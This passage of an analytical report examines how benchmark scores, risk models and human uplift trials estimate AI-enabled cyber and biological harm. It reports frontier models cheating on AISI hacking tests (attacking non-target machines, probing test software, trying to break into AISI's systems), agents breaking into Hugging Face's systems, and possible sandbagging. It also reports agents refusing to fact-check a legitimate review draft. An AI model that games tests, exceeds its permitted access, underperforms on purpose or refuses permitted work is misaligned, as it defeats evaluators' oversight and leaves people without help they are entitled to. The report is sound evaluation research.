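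### How $67.9 billion of added harm arises

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then estimated how much harm Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. For the theft of login details by email, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $80 billion. They assumed that AI would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed. The 1.92 million additional successes would add $19.2 billion of harm.

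The ten calculations fall into three groups:

| Attackers | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill criminals, including fraudsters and those who rent ransomware | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Organised groups that attack large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| The most skilled groups and states | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

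About 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill attacks. These are very different from the usual picture of AI-enabled hacking, in which a model breaks into a well-defended network by itself.

The calculation counts only the new attempts and assumes that existing attackers carry on without AI, so it leaves out part of the effect that the general formula describes. In the earlier example, this would count 300 attempts at 15%, or $90 million, and ignore the better results of the first 1,000. If existing low-skill and organised attackers also used the model and reached the success rates that Anterola and colleagues assumed for new attempts, the same inputs would give about $164 billion.

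The calculation uses a test result in only one place. Anterola and colleagues estimated the probability that an AI-assisted attack on a large company would succeed as the share of attempts in which the model finished AISI's range The Last Ones. That share was 6 in 10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview. At 2 in 10, the rate they used for GPT-5.5, the total is $55.9 billion. It would still be $49.9 billion if the model never finished the range, and $79.9 billion if it always did.

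Most of the estimated harm does not depend on the test. A model that failed the range completely would still account for nearly three quarters of the headline figure, because the authors assumed it would help fraudsters and other low-skill criminals. Saturation of the range is therefore a minor problem for this risk model, and the lack of any test for the low-skill attacks matters more.

Treating the range result as a real success rate is also questionable, since the range had no active defenders. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the same probability by multiplying step probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and got 8.4%. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. Using the lower figure would cut the added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

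### Restricted access and better defence

The developer's choice of who may use the model changes the total far more than the range result does. Anterola and colleagues gave public access an exposure of 1 and scaled the other options relative to it. The results below show added harm in billions of dollars a year, for low, central and high estimates of the baseline.

| Who can use the model | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
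|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone can use it online | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The company's own staff | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

The exposure figures are guesses. For vetted access, they range from 0.1% of the public level for the least skilled attackers to 9% for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Anterola and colleagues describe the figures as targets for auditors to check. On the central estimate, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to reduce the added harm to $1 billion.

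Leaks could make that impossible. In this model, exposure is the product of four factors (how many attackers get access, how much of the AI model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection) plus a separate amount for leakage, such as theft of the AI model. If leakage alone came to 2% of public exposure, the company could screen its customers perfectly and still miss the target.

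The $67.9 billion estimate also excludes the help that AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues tested the effect of including it by assuming that better defence cancels part of the added harm from low-skill attacks. The total falls to $55.5 billion if defence cancels a quarter of that harm, $30.7 billion if it cancels three quarters, and about $18.25 billion if it cancels all of it. They chose low-skill attacks because they believe defensive AI is most mature there, though they cite no measurement for this. Lukosiute and colleagues go further and allow that AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial.

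Most of the inputs are the authors' priors. They chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and costs for the ten kinds of attack so that the results would add up to $500 billion, so the large share of low-skill attacks is an assumption. They also chose how much the numbers of attempts increase.

Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim, that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of gross harm a year. This holds across the whole range of baselines. At the central baseline, the total would fall to $1 billion only if every assumed increase in the number of attempts were divided by 68, so that AI added about 0.3% to email attacks instead of 20%.

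The claim is robust mainly because $1 billion is 0.2% of $500 billion, so almost any noticeable help to criminals would add that much harm. It can still fail if several assumptions change together. For example, the added harm is about $0.55 billion if defence cancels all the low-skill harm, attacks on large companies succeed 8.4% of the time, and the baseline is $100 billion.

### Annual totals and single incidents

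The $1 billion comparison comes from two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As Anterola and colleagues describe them, both require companies to deal with catastrophic risks, defined as those that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident, so a million separate frauds of $1,000 each would not qualify, even though they total $1 billion.

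Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. Their inputs show how much the unit matters. Only two of their ten kinds of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and national-scale compromise ($10 billion), cost more than $1 billion per success. They assumed that AI would add about 1.4 attempts a year across the two and that hardly any would succeed. On those numbers, AI causes one extra billion-dollar incident about every 380 years but adds $67.9 billion of harm every year.

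That does not show that such incidents are unlikely, because Anterola and colleagues assumed that a model like Mythos Preview would give little help to states and the most skilled groups. Their baseline for large attacks also looks too high. It implies that, without AI, there would be about six $3 billion infrastructure attacks a year and a $10 billion national-scale attack roughly every ten months. By comparison, $10 billion is a high-end estimate of the total cost of WannaCry, a computer worm that spread worldwide in 2017.

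GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models single incidents in which a worm destroys data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. It identifies the main bottleneck as developing "elite exploits", which take control of widely used software and spread without anyone clicking on anything. It then uses past cases and a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters to estimate the added damage if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop these exploits. A model like this is closer to what SB 53 covers, but it would miss most of the everyday fraud that dominates the annual total.

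Both units are useful. A law about catastrophes can reasonably exclude small frauds, however many there are, because the police and banks already deal with them. But a developer that looks only at single incidents could add tens of billions of dollars to yearly losses without crossing a threshold. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that companies must assess, and that this could also include a large increase in smaller attacks.

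### A trigger based on one successful run

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for all companies. A model would require stronger safeguards once it had completed all of The Last Ones. They chose this range because it tests a complete attack, and rejected Cybench because models had saturated it.

The trigger is a capability threshold, and they say it would stand even if all their dollar figures changed. They justify it by noting that no model released before 2026 had completed the range. This is slightly surprising after several pages of expected-harm calculations, but probably wise given how weak many of the inputs are. In April 2026 the rule would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold of its own.

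The rule fixes the computing budget at 100 million tokens per attempt, because models do better with larger budgets, and requires testers to set the number of attempts in advance. It applies only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. This condition is meant to avoid reacting to a single lucky run, but it doesn't, because with the exact interval that Anterola and colleagues specify, one success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero.

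The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that completes the range 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger would prefer a test with few attempts.

The proposal has two higher levels. The lower of the two covers models that find unknown software flaws by themselves. Anterola and colleagues think AI has already reached this level for open-source software, where a system called TitanCA found 203 confirmed flaws. The top level covers complete attacks on well-defended targets. AISI's Zero Energy results are the most relevant evidence so far for this level, although the test network had no security staff.

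Outsiders could check whether a model had completed a standard range, but no existing body could enforce the rule. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for failing to meet a standard shared by all companies.

### Why the method gives no number for biology

The same formula applies to biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues tried to use it but concluded that there was too little evidence to produce a figure.

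In hacking, each part of the formula has some connection to recorded events. Researchers can count reported breaches, study what they cost and watch models attack simulated networks. In biology, there have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the casualties are hypothetical.

Even 50 years without such an attack would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with any yearly probability up to about 6%. That record would be too short to distinguish between the median estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, which were 0.3% a year and 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists.

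AI has helped most with the steps that depend on information, such as planning, and much less with those that need materials or manual skill. Suppose the chance of completing the planning stage rises from 50% to 100%, while the chance of completing everything after it stays at 1 in 1,000. The overall probability rises from 0.05% to 0.1%. A saturated test of planning knowledge would provide almost no evidence about the later steps, which keep the overall probability low.

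This reassurance is limited because a model that allows only one way through a difficult stage will underestimate the danger if an attacker has more than one. Anterola and colleagues also cite work on laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design, which could turn some practical obstacles into problems of information. None of that work demonstrates a complete attack, but it suggests estimates for the difficult stages will go out of date.

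Biology has no equivalent of The Last Ones, an unsaturated test that covers the whole process and that several organisations accept. So Anterola and colleagues only describe what a trigger would need. Experts would have to estimate AI's effect on each stage, and nobody has yet collected those estimates. A simulation would then combine them. The trigger would apply if the probability of success rose by some agreed factor, such as two, and if the gains came in the stages that depend on materials and manual skill.

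A direct forecast of a 0.3% yearly chance of more than 100,000 deaths implies at least 300 expected deaths a year. But that figure rests on overall judgement rather than estimates for each stage, so critics can't check or dispute individual steps. A stage-by-stage model would fix that problem but not the lack of data. Researchers may be able to detect a badly wrong ransomware model from several years of crime figures, but a model of biological attacks could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still fit everything that has happened so far.

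## The view that benchmark scores are poor measures of harm

A risk model starts from test results, and sceptics think these are its weakest part. They argue that careful calculation cannot correct for a score that does not track danger.

Critics who hold this view question the validity of benchmarks, a term from measurement science for whether a test measures what people use it to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A test has content validity if it covers the whole ability, not just the part that is easy to test, and predictive validity if its scores predict what happens in real use. A written driving exam has poor content validity because it doesn't test steering, but it could still have some predictive validity if people who fail it crash more often. Tests for dangerous AI abilities have obvious gaps in content, and researchers can hardly check whether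 these tests predict anything because AI-assisted attacks are so new.

Even SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, says in its *2025 in Review* that it is "an open question" how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk.

Sceptics have at least five separate objections, and some of them imply that the tests make models look safer than they are.

### The steps that are easy to test

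*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an Epoch AI article, covers the biology evaluations of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no results.

Some of the questions were very different from anything an attacker would do. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find an error inserted into a public laboratory protocol, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. The WMDP questions often resembled a science quiz, possibly because they were written for research on getting models to "unlearn" hazardous information. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was much more informative, since it tests practical knowledge that virologists rarely write down.

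Even a good set of questions cannot test physical skills. Making a biological weapon takes such skills, which people learn by practice, and usually a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The companies' tests barely covered either, so a high score can overstate the danger.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urges governments to establish more precise accounts of how AI would increase physical harm, and to avoid mandating tests that lack theoretical validity or rigour. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a University of Virginia researcher with about 15 years in and around biodefence, focuses on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

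Ho and Berg also give the best reply to this objection. Expert virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and plenty of people already have access to laboratories. Some of the knowledge that virologists rarely write down is about what went wrong in an experiment, which a written test can cover. They conclude that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4. Both conclusions follow from the asymmetry behind rule-out tests, where a poor score is reassuring but a high one is "highly ambiguous".

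Gaps in benchmark coverage can also hide danger. RAND points out that few benchmarks test whether AI agents can choose and operate specialised biology software, some of which could help design weapons. Using such software well normally takes deep expertise, and a model could acquire that skill without any change in its scores on the usual benchmarks.

Outsiders often cannot tell what a test covers. Ho and Berg cite a trial in the Claude Opus 4 system card in which people using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for serious concern was five times that, or 125%. The scoring scale may have gone above 100%, but the card did not explain it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard under which companies would disclose what each chemical or biological test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. A company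 can have good reasons to keep dangerous questions secret, but disclosing the range of possible scores would not be dangerous.

### No defenders, no mess, no consequences

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmarks often overestimate how useful AI systems are in changing, real-world settings. It cites a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. This evidence applies only partly to hacking, because a criminal does not need well-documented code.

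The absence of defenders matters more. Even Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, had nobody watching for an intrusion. Failed attempts also rarely have consequences in tests. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 20% of attempts. With ten attempts and no consequences for failure, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failed attempt has a 30% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out for good, the chance of success falls to 45%, although the model is as skilled as before. In this respect too, a test score will usually overstate the danger.

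*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's science ministry (DSIT) and cyber-defence agency (NCSC), concedes that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world performance. The same page describes the models of spring 2026 as a "step-change" in cyber capabilities. The agency that has acted most visibly on test results apparently considers them worth acting on even when the tests are unrealistic.

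One reply to the objection is that attackers choose their targets. Many small companies have no security staff, so a range without defenders fairly represents them, and an attacker shut out of one company can move on to the next. Another reply is that models have already shown some of these skills outside a test, as when AI agents running an evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. That incident proves such a break-in is possible, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody counted the real systems that agents tried and failed to enter.

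### The computing budget

Whether a model passes a test can depend on when the evaluator stops it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 20 million would have concluded that none of the models could complete the attack.

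AISI compared the length of each task for a skilled human with the smallest number of tokens that any model had needed to solve it, using 78 hacking tasks and METR's 211 software tasks. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the most like real operations. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the time horizon of the best models (at an 80% success rate) rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

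Those are large increases, though smaller than the formula would allow. If the models had been limited only by tokens, a budget 20 times as large should have let them complete tasks at least 20 times as long. The actual increase was about sevenfold, so the models probably also failed long tasks because they lacked skill. The 14-hour figure may be partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's earlier estimates would take an expert 12 hours.

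The token budget also changes how fast progress appears, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI had earlier measured a doubling time of 4.7 months with the small budget, and a trend 60% steeper would shorten that to about 2.9 months.

A small computing budget, unlike a missing laboratory step, makes a model look safer than it is. The effect depends on the subject, because more computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see if it crashes. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

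Evaluators can also give models too many attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind some of AISI's results, allowed models up to 999 submissions in a single run. That is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker soon finds out whether an exploit worked, but not for laboratory work.

The best reply is to report how performance changes with budget instead of giving a single number, as AISI now does by testing models at several budgets. In a note on metrics, METR suggests that a raw score is good enough where extra spending hardly affects it, and that other cases need a measure that accounts for spending. Attackers also have budgets, but few serious criminals would be put off by the $168 that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs.

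### Cheating and leaked answers

Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task as set. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. An automated monitor searched the records of AISI's hacking tests and found that every model in the analysis had attempted to cheat, though none had been instructed to. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked machines that were not the target, and some probed the testing software for the answer.

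The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). The rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Asking the models about it afterwards was little help, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Successful cheating makes a score overstate ability, but the rate of attempts roughly limits how much. Even if all 67 of GPT-5.4's detected attempts had succeeded unnoticed, they could have raised its score by at most 14 percentage points. The monitor probably missed some attempts, so the true limit is somewhat higher, but it is still far too low to explain a rise in success on expert-level tasks from zero to 73% in a year. AISI also reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand, and to its knowledge no undetected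 cheating has inflated the results.

*Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biodefence, quotes METR as saying that none of its numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol was a robust measurement, and complains that no clear rules exist for what counts as cheating. The way an evaluator scores cheating can also change the result considerably. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, solves 14 by cheating and fails 26. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 74% if it counts as success and 70% if the evaluator discards the runs in which the model cheated.

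Cheating on a hacking test is not obviously reassuring. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, setting off a security alert. A score would show only that the model had failed the task, not the ingenuity and persistence of its attempt, which are useful to an attacker.

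Leaked answers cause a similar overstatement, and may be one reason GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ExploitBench's newer flaws. The usual remedy is to use private questions and new tasks, but these work only until the questions leak or the tasks grow old, and every replacement makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

### Refusals and deliberate failure

A model can also score badly because it refuses to answer. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. When Turner used AI agents to check the facts in a draft of the review, nearly every model refused because of the subject, so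 Turner checked the draft by hand.

Evaluators often correct for refusals by leaving out the unanswered questions, which can make the scores very uncertain. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets 7 of the other 10 right, its raw score is 7% and its corrected score is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 93%. The 10 questions it answered may also be easier, or less dangerous, than the 90 it refused. In SecureBio's tests in April 2026, Claude Opus 4 outscored an early version of GPT-5.5 on questions about high-risk pathogens, but Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of them.

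A model can say it refuses a task and still give some of the answer. SecureBio found that the early version of GPT-5.5 would sometimes decline a task, offer a harmless alternative, and then solve much of the original task while working on that alternative. On one protein-design task, it said it was refusing in every run but still earned points.

A refusal makes a model look too safe if evaluators want to know what it could do for someone who gets past its safeguards. But if they want to know what ordinary users can get from it, a refusal that holds should count towards the score. AISI is interested in the underlying ability, so it runs its hacking tests with developers' filters switched off, though it acknowledges that the public does not get the models this way.

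Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to correct because it is hidden. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes two ways it could happen. A model may recognise a test and conceal what it can do, or a company may suppress its model's performance on a test that would trigger costly safeguards. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, but SecureBio still regards the problem as unsolved. The possibility of sandbagging makes a low score less reassuring, but it does not affect how a perfect score should be interpreted.

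### Intent and opportunity

A perfect test of ability would still leave out the attacker. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, break the likelihood that people will use an AI system for a particular harmful purpose into three questions:

- **Plausibility:** can the system do this at all, even once?
- **Performance:** how well does it do it, at what cost, and how much better than other methods?
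- **Observed use:** do people use it for this in practice?

The framework uses different methods to assess plausibility, performance and use. Expert testers can establish plausibility by trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Benchmarks and experiments measure performance. Evidence of use has to come from companies' monitoring, investigators, journalists and incident databases. A saturated benchmark therefore helps answer the question of plausibility and part of the question of performance, but not the question of use.

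Goldstein and Sastry stress that the likelihood of misuse depends on the skills, resources and intentions of the people involved, which are hard to discover. Suppose a model raises the success rate of some attack from 10% to 20%. With the same test score, the model would add 100 successes a year if 1,000 people attempted the attack every year, but only one a century if one person attempted it every ten years.

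The objection is strong against anyone who treats a capability threshold as a measure of harm. It is weaker against risk models, which include a separate estimate of the number of attempts, although experts disagree more about that estimate than about the probabilities of success. Companies also have to assess a model before its first release, when there is no evidence of how people use it. Even after release, the known incidents are an unrepresentative sample because criminals and spies hide what they do.

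A harm estimate that leaves out intent overstates the danger when few people want to carry out the attack, or when those who do lack materials and opportunity. It understates the danger when a cheap and capable tool leads more people to try.

### Which way the errors point

| Problem with the test | Effect on apparent danger | Scores it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out physical and practical steps | Overstates | High |
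| It leaves out useful skills, such as operating biology software | Understates | Any |
| It has no defenders, mess or penalty for failure | Usually overstates | High |
| The computing budget is too small | Understates | Low |
| It allows more tries than an attacker would get | Overstates | High |
| The model cheats or has seen the answers | Overstates | High |
| The model refuses | Understates, if users can get past the refusal | Low |
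| The model underperforms on purpose | Understates | Low |
| It ignores intent and opportunity | Either | Any |

The table shows that the likely direction of error depends on the score, so these problems do not together show that AI risk is exaggerated, as sceptics sometimes argue. A model that has solved every task on a test cannot have run out of tokens, refused or held back, which rules out three of the problems that make models look too safe. Most of the remaining problems suggest that a perfect score overstates the danger. With a low score, most of the likely errors make the model look too safe. Nobody has measured these errors well enough for evaluators to correct for them.

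This view is a problem for companies, which for years used low scores to rule out danger. Ho and Berg's view that a low score is reassuring holds only if the testers had a large enough budget and the model performed to its full ability. SecureBio accepts this condition and warns that wrongly ruling out a biological danger would be far worse than a false alarm.

SecureBio defends the tests mainly on price. It ranks the evidence on biological risk, from weakest to strongest, as theoretical arguments, tests on computers, trials with people, and actual incidents. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun on the next model, while a trial with enough participants costs millions and soon goes out of date. On this view, people who dismiss the tests altogether are asking for evidence that nobody could supply in time.

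The defence gives a persuasive reason to keep testing, but it does not show how much a given score should change anyone's estimate of risk, because a benchmark can be cheap to run and still measure the wrong thing.

### Tests along a pathway to harm

The more constructive reply is to build tests that resemble the harm more closely. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) presents one such test, made at SecureBio for AI agents in biology, and sets out seven design principles. A good benchmark should test abilities that could contribute to serious harm, without spreading dangerous information. It should cover a range of abilities and test models as agents with software tools, because people now use them that way. It should also be objectively scored, be quick to run, and include precisely described human experts for comparison.

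The remaining principle, which is the most relevant to the sceptics' case, is that the tasks should correspond to steps on one pathway to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the whole pathway.

ABC-Bench has three tasks about how someone might acquire a dangerous piece of DNA. The model designs short pieces that would join into a longer sequence, redesigns pieces so that suppliers' safety checks would miss them, and writes instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for the task about safety checks. They ran eight models ten times on each task and paid biologists with doctorates or similar experience to attempt the same tasks, allowing up to five hours per task. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

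| Task | Experts' average | Best model score |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 1.00 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Getting past suppliers' checks | 0.22 | 0.78 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 1.00 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |

The comparison with experts favors the models because the tasks required computer code, whereas a biologist would normally design DNA pieces by hand or with dedicated software. Some of the experts' errors were programming errors. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task. Liu and colleagues name the reliance on code as the most important limitation of the benchmark's coverage, so the benchmark still has the old problem of testing what is easy to test.

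Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, which few benchmarks do. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial kit and photographs of the robot, and passed error messages back to the model until its code ran. The robot assembled the harmless test DNA correctly in all three attempts, a better result than the model achieved in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model had not always checked its work in the simulator, whereas it had to fix its errors in the real set-up. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, but they are still a useful counterexample to the assumption that models always do worse in the real world than in a test.

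Multiplying the scores along the pathway, as a risk model multiplies probabilities, would be wrong because the scores include partial credit. For the safety-check and robot tasks, it would give 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and about 4% for the average expert. But an average of 0.78 could mean that the model fully succeeded in 78% of attempts, or that it met most of the criteria every time and never fully succeeded. A pathway test would need to report complete successes and cover the rest of the pathway to support this calculation. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes the three tasks as a narrow slice, and cautions that the results do not show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing biological weapons.

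Following a pathway to harm makes a test more relevant but not harder, and tests of this kind also saturate quickly. Models had achieved perfect scores on two of the three tasks before Liu and colleagues presented the benchmark at a conference in July 2026. Even models released in May 2025 came close, with Claude Sonnet 4 scoring 0.96 on designing DNA pieces and Claude Opus 4 scoring 0.93 on programming the robot.

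The task that still separates the models is getting past suppliers' checks, which has no published method to follow. Models also refuse this task most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, so the benchmark has no score for three of the strongest models on its most informative task. Developers could fill this gap by testing versions of their models without safeguards.

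A saturated benchmark can still contain useful questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), analysed results with item response theory, which estimates how difficult each task is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a group of hard ones still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks theorised to be relevant to real-world risks. If that theory is right, these gains are better evidence of growing danger than a rising average score would be.

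New tests may not arrive fast enough to replace saturated ones. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk, found that the newest automated test for the company's higher threshold dated from 28 May 2026, several models earlier. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organisations and to run more evaluations with people.

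SecureBio suggests using those evaluations to improve cheap benchmarks. Researchers would record where an AI model misled participants in a laboratory trial or helped them out of difficulty, then check whether a benchmark detects the same things. If it does, they could run it on each new model as a rough substitute for repeating the trial. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", after the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection without waiting for people to fall ill.

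## Whether AI help makes people better at dangerous tasks

SecureBio's low-cost substitute for trials can only be as good as the trials it copies. Researchers have run several such trials in biology and hacking. The results bear on the first question that divides the three views, which is whether a person is more likely to succeed at a dangerous task with a model that saturates the benchmarks than without it.

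### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, the organisers randomly assign participants to two groups and give everyone the same task. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use an AI model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated. Graders who don't know who had AI then measure an outcome, such as whether a plan is feasible or an experiment worked.

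A trial's result comes closer to measuring harm than a benchmark score does because it estimates P₁ − P₀, the change in the probability of success, which a risk model needs. Unlike a benchmark score, it also reflects how people use the model, including when they ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer or ignore a right one. But a trial covers only part of an attack, and for safety the task has to be a written plan or a harmless stand-in.

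Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, to find out whether people add anything or just pass on its answers. They measure uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio makes different tasks easy to compare, but it doesn't show the starting success rate. If AI raises the rate from 0.1% to 1%, the ratio U is 10 and there are 9 more successes per 1,000 attempts. If AI raises the rate from 40% to 80%, U is only 2, but there are 400 more successes per 1,000 attempts.

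When nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has turned an incapable person into a real threat. A small trial can't establish that, because the true success rate without AI could be as high as 31% even if none of ten people succeeds.

### Plans on paper

The best-known early trial is a RAND study published in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the study was likely to detect only a very large effect. If seven teams had worked without a model and eight with one, it would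 have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one and a half standard deviations.

Around the same time, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 people and found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards received much higher marks from biodefence experts than people with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had only 8 to 10 members each, and it lists no such trial for the six other companies it reviewed. The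 contrast with RAND's result suggests that models had improved a good deal in two years, though the trials also differed in their tasks and graders.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a harder trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The last column below gives an illustrative chance of a protocol having no critical failures, calculated as if all 18 were equally likely and independent.

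| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures | Implied chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 | 1.1% |

The people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six people with only the internet. But nobody in any group wrote a complete one, so the measured success rate was zero with or without AI. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable, but even that would imply only a 15% chance of a flawless protocol on the same assumptions.

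People using Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

In the largest planning trial, run by Amazon, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with little scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some worked without AI, some had a pre-release model from the start, and some used the model only to revise a plan they had already written. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. Yet only the radiological plans showed uplift above the threshold Amazon considered material. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, a repeat test found no uplift above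 that threshold.

Amazon counted a gain only if it was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real dangers, so the results for the other three kinds of weapon are less reassuring than they look. For instance, the model did improve the operational side of the chemical plans when people used it for revision.

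### Biology problems on a computer

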